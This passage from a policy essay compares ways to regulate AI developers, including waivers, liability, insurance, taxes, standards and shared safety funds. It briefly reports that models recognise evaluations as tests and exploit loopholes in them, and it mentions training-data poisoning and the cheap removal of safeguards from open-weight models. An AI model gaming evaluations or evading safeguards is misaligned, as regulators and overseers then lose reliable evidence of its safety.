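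The same rule would be far stricter for open-weight models. Their developers can't guarantee that anyone will run a filter, so the waiver would be the only lawful way to release the weights. To qualify, a developer would need a model that stays safe after others alter it. LawAI, a legal research group, recommends that Congress require developers to build in safeguards that people can't easily remove. Filtering the training data comes closest to meeting that standard, but an attacker who has the missing text may need less than $100 of computing to undo it. The law would have to define "easily", perhaps by setting a minimum cost for removing the safeguards, including the cost of finding the text.

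Senator Cynthia Lummis's proposed RISE Act of 2025 offered a bigger reward. It would have protected developers who disclosed their training data and evaluation methods from some lawsuits over professionals' use of AI, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team advised Lummis's office, objected that a company could accept liability and keep its specifications secret. The water rule also lets a city opt out, by building the filtration plant. The bill's greater weakness is that it rewarded disclosure, whereas New York had to show that its water was clean.

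### The missing measurement

AI can't yet copy the design's numerical limit on the source, even though a developer could automatically generate enough test conversations. If a model gives dangerous help in a share p of conversations, the chance that n independent tests all come back clean is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A regulator would therefore need about three million clean conversations to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million.

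But the result would hold only for conversations like those in the test. New York samples the same water its customers drink, while attackers write prompts that no AI tester has thought of. Bengio and colleagues report that models recognise evaluations as tests and now exploit loopholes in them more often. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that researchers can learn a great deal by attacking a model but still can't tell when they have tested it enough to call it safe.

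A regulator could perhaps grant a narrow waiver today. Scoring no better than chance on several hard virology tests would be fair evidence that a model couldn't supply the knowledge from memory, though it might still use a paper that somebody pasted in. There is no comparable score for deception or unauthorised hacking. METR's reviewers had this problem when they tried to judge Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to be badly misaligned.

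### Liability

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, makes a developer bear a larger share of the harm's cost. Courts assess harm that has already happened, so no one has to measure safety in advance.

Liability's effect on the choice of safeguard depends on what the victim has to prove. Under negligence, the victim must show that the developer was careless, which favours precautions that a court can see and compare with other companies' practices, such as filters, logs and test records. Under strict liability, the developer pays however careful it was, so it has reason to choose whatever prevents the most harm for the money. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, argued for strict liability for the most capable models, called frontier models.

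The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted two kinds of model state bill. One would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm and let victims sue within six years of discovering their injury. The other, based on product liability, would have courts decide whether a model was defective by looking at its human control mechanisms, security and testing before deployment. This second kind tends to favor upstream safety. It would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Developers know that people strip the safety training from open-weight models, so that change would be hard to call unforeseeable.

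The SAFE AI Act, which is not law, has the most ambitious liability rules in Congress. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline on 19 November 2026. The discussion draft that followed would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). This describes the attack on Hugging Face much better than it describes a user asking for help with a poison, so the rule would encourage safety training, secure testing and monitoring of agents more than filters against misuse. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months. The CLAIM Act, a separate proposal from Representative Lori Trahan that is also not law, would make it easier for outsiders to sue a developer, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*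 (Wu, 2026).

The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with AI agents have revived the debate over liability, including for harm done during testing. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software and are due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. But they compensate only individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position couldn't use them.

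Tsoy raises a difficulty for all of these plans. Making a model's provider liable for accidents has a similar outcome to making the firms that build on the model liable, because the provider can pass the cost on through its fees. Suppose accidents cost $2 per unit of use, the provider could cut this to $1, and the two sides share any gain equally. The provider gains 50 cents from its safety work whoever is liable. If the firm is liable, it saves $1 and the provider raises its fee by 50 cents. If the provider is liable, it saves $1 but the firm bargains the fee down by 50 cents.

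The Future of Life Institute's bills would void contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's liability, but the developer could achieve much the same effect by charging a higher fee. Even so, Tsoy's result gives reason to doubt that moving a cost between firms would achieve much, but it is a weaker argument against liability for harm to outsiders. If nobody in the supply chain previously paid for that $2 of harm, liability would raise the provider's gain from preventing it from nothing to 50 cents.

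### Insurance

A law could require developers to insure against the harm they might cause. This would help when a developer couldn't pay for a disaster itself. It would also make developers pay for the risk every year, before any disaster happened. If there were a 1% chance each year of $10 billion in damage, the expected cost would be $100 million a year, so an insurer would charge at least that. A safeguard that halved the chance would save the developer about $50 million a year if the insurer noticed and lowered the premium.

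Insurers would probably reward developers for filters first, because an inspector can run known attacks against a filter and check that it is switched on. Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off for contractors' traffic for 11 months, a fault that an inspection might catch. Provenance records are also easy to inspect. The effect of safety training on a model's behaviour is much harder to price, and if an insurer charges careful and careless developers the same, neither can lower its premium by improving.

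The main objection is that insurers have little history for estimating the losses. Many claims could also arrive at once. House fires are mostly independent, but a single flaw in a popular model could harm thousands of customers in the same week. Insurers would cap their payouts to protect themselves, and the public would still bear the largest losses.

### A tax

A government could in principle tax each developer by the harm its models are expected to do, but in practice it can measure electricity, computing and the number of tokens sold, none of which shows how safe a model is. A tax on tokens would charge the same for a homework answer as for a scam message of the same length. A tax on computing would fall slightly harder on a careful developer, since safeguards use computing too. It would also hardly affect the choice between data filtering and the newest output filters, because both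 use so little. The government could give a rebate for safer models, but it would then need the measure of safety that the waiver lacks.

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, discuss these measurement problems and warn that companies may move computing to places with lower taxes. They still see practical advantages in a tax, because tax authorities already know how to assess, collect and audit, and Congress can pass it through budget reconciliation with a simple majority, avoiding the Senate filibuster that blocks many other bills. Virginia has approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

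The best of their reasons for an AI tax may be a different one, to pay for oversight. Even if the tax didn't directly change developers' behaviour, it could pay the people who develop better tests.

### Mandatory standards

Under a standard, a developer must take certain steps or achieve certain results, and is penalized if it falls short. Existing law mostly requires disclosure. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used for training. This upstream duty also covers open-weight models, but the summary only has to outline the sources. It wouldn't help anyone find 250 planted documents, and developers don't have to remove anything. In the United States, *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, describes a March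 2026 bill that would require transparency about how developers build and train models.

The newer US proposals go further, and as of 4 December 2026 none was law. Hashim and colleagues compare three, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies, to test models against government standards before the companies use them internally or release them.
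- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release and rely on independent organisations for testing.
- Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also use independent organisations, but would set no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act would also add civil penalties and let states adopt stronger rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office. A Senate draft from September combined a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models but would have overridden state AI laws, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

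Requiring tests before internal use favours upstream work, because a filter on the public product doesn't stop a model from misbehaving in the developer's own laboratory. Requiring tests before release could favour either approach, depending on whether evaluators test the bare model or the complete product with its filters. The public will use a closed model through the complete product, but someone could steal the weights and run the model without the filters, so evaluators have reason to test both.

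Outside checks on AI developers in the United States are mostly voluntary for now. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments signed in September, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). A coalition letter to the Senate from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had asked for mandatory, independent audits. Audits also need consequences, so *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* objects to a federal proposal that would have required audits twice a year without stopping a developer from releasing a model that did badly.

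Amodei's November essay proposed a stronger law. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes its own regulation to suit itself.

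The worry is reasonable, because if compliance costs $50 million a year, it takes 1% of revenue at a company that brings in $5 billion and half at one that brings in $100 million. A law can avoid much of this by exempting smaller companies, as the proposal with twice-yearly audits did by applying only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The long wait and the power to block training would also be a considerable burden on Anthropic itself.

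An earlier draft bill, which Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and Politico published in October, is better evidence of self-interest. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. Sacks fears rules that would burden Anthropic's rivals and Hashim fears rules that would require too little of Anthropic, but both concerns are reasons for Congress to get its technical advice from people the developers don't pay.

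### A shared fund and the antitrust suit

Developers or their customers could also pay into a common fund. Tsoy suggests that a regulator could subsidise a provider's safety work and raise part of the money by taxing the firms that benefit. In the earlier example, the provider lost $10 million on safety work that left each of ten firms $5 million better off. If each firm had to pay $1.5 million into a fund for the work, the provider would gain $5 million overall and each firm would still gain $3.5 million.

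A fund suits upstream work particularly well because a list of poisoned websites, or a classifier for cleaning training data, is expensive to make but cheap to copy. Several developers can share one, and open-weight developers could use it too. The drawback is that a document missed by one developer's filter would also get past the others using the same list or classifier.

Other funds pay victims. Every owner of a large US nuclear reactor must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident anywhere in the country costs more than that, each owner must also contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. This gives each owner a reason to care how the others run their plants. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) treats quick relief for victims and deterrence as separate aims. A fund with flat contributions would provide only relief.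 To deter developers, it would have to charge the riskier ones more, which again requires somebody to measure the risk.

If developers organise a fund themselves, they also have to consider competition law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

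Altman is probably right about much of the work. US courts treat an agreement between competitors to sell less or sell later far more harshly than joint research. A 1984 law tells courts to weigh the benefits of joint research against any harm to competition, and limits the damages if the partners notified the government. A shared dataset or a common set of safety tests should qualify fairly easily.

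A joint delay carries much more antitrust risk, even with a sincere safety motive. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, because antitrust law doesn't allow the defence that competition itself is harmful. The suit may therefore encourage developers to pay jointly for tools rather than agree to wait, even though a model that fails its tests may need extra time most of all. Developers wouldn't need an agreement if Congress imposed the wait, which supports the case for the law Amodei proposed. Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

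### Fixing a technique or fixing a result

A rule that names a technique is easy to enforce, because an inspector only has to check whether the developer uses it. But the technique may soon be out of date. Suppose a regulator had required developers in early 2025 to use the best published design for an output filter, which had separate classifiers for requests and answers. Within about a year, Anthropic had a design that cost about a thirtieth as much to run and seems to have been at least as strong. Developers would have had to keep the more expensive filter until the regulator changed the rule.

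Economic rules can go out of date in the same way. Qian and colleagues study what consumers gain from AI products, not how safe the products are. They find that subsidies for computing help consumers only when computing and data preparation are cheap enough, while policies that promote price competition help only when those costs are high. The better policy can therefore change as computing gets cheaper.

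A rule that sets a required result lets the developer choose between clean data, safety training and filters, which is attractive when nobody knows which will be cheapest next year. New York's exception worked because the regulator could count bacteria. AI has no agreed equivalent, so a law that only requires "safe" models lets whoever runs the tests define "safe". The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing one developer's proposals for federal rules, notes that the testing organisations those proposals rely on would have to start from scratch. In its view, liability for severe harm is the part that would give the other duties consequences, but also the hardest to define.

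Many lawmakers have settled on a middle option, which is to make developers write, publish and follow their own safety plans. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes this as an emerging consensus. A company can change its plan as quickly as the technology changes, and a court can check whether the company followed it, but the company also decides how much to promise.

A regulator that does prescribe a technique could give the requirement an end date. New York has to requalify for its waiver at least every ten years. For an AI filter, one year would be more realistic, after which the requirement would lapse unless the regulator had new evidence that the technique still worked.
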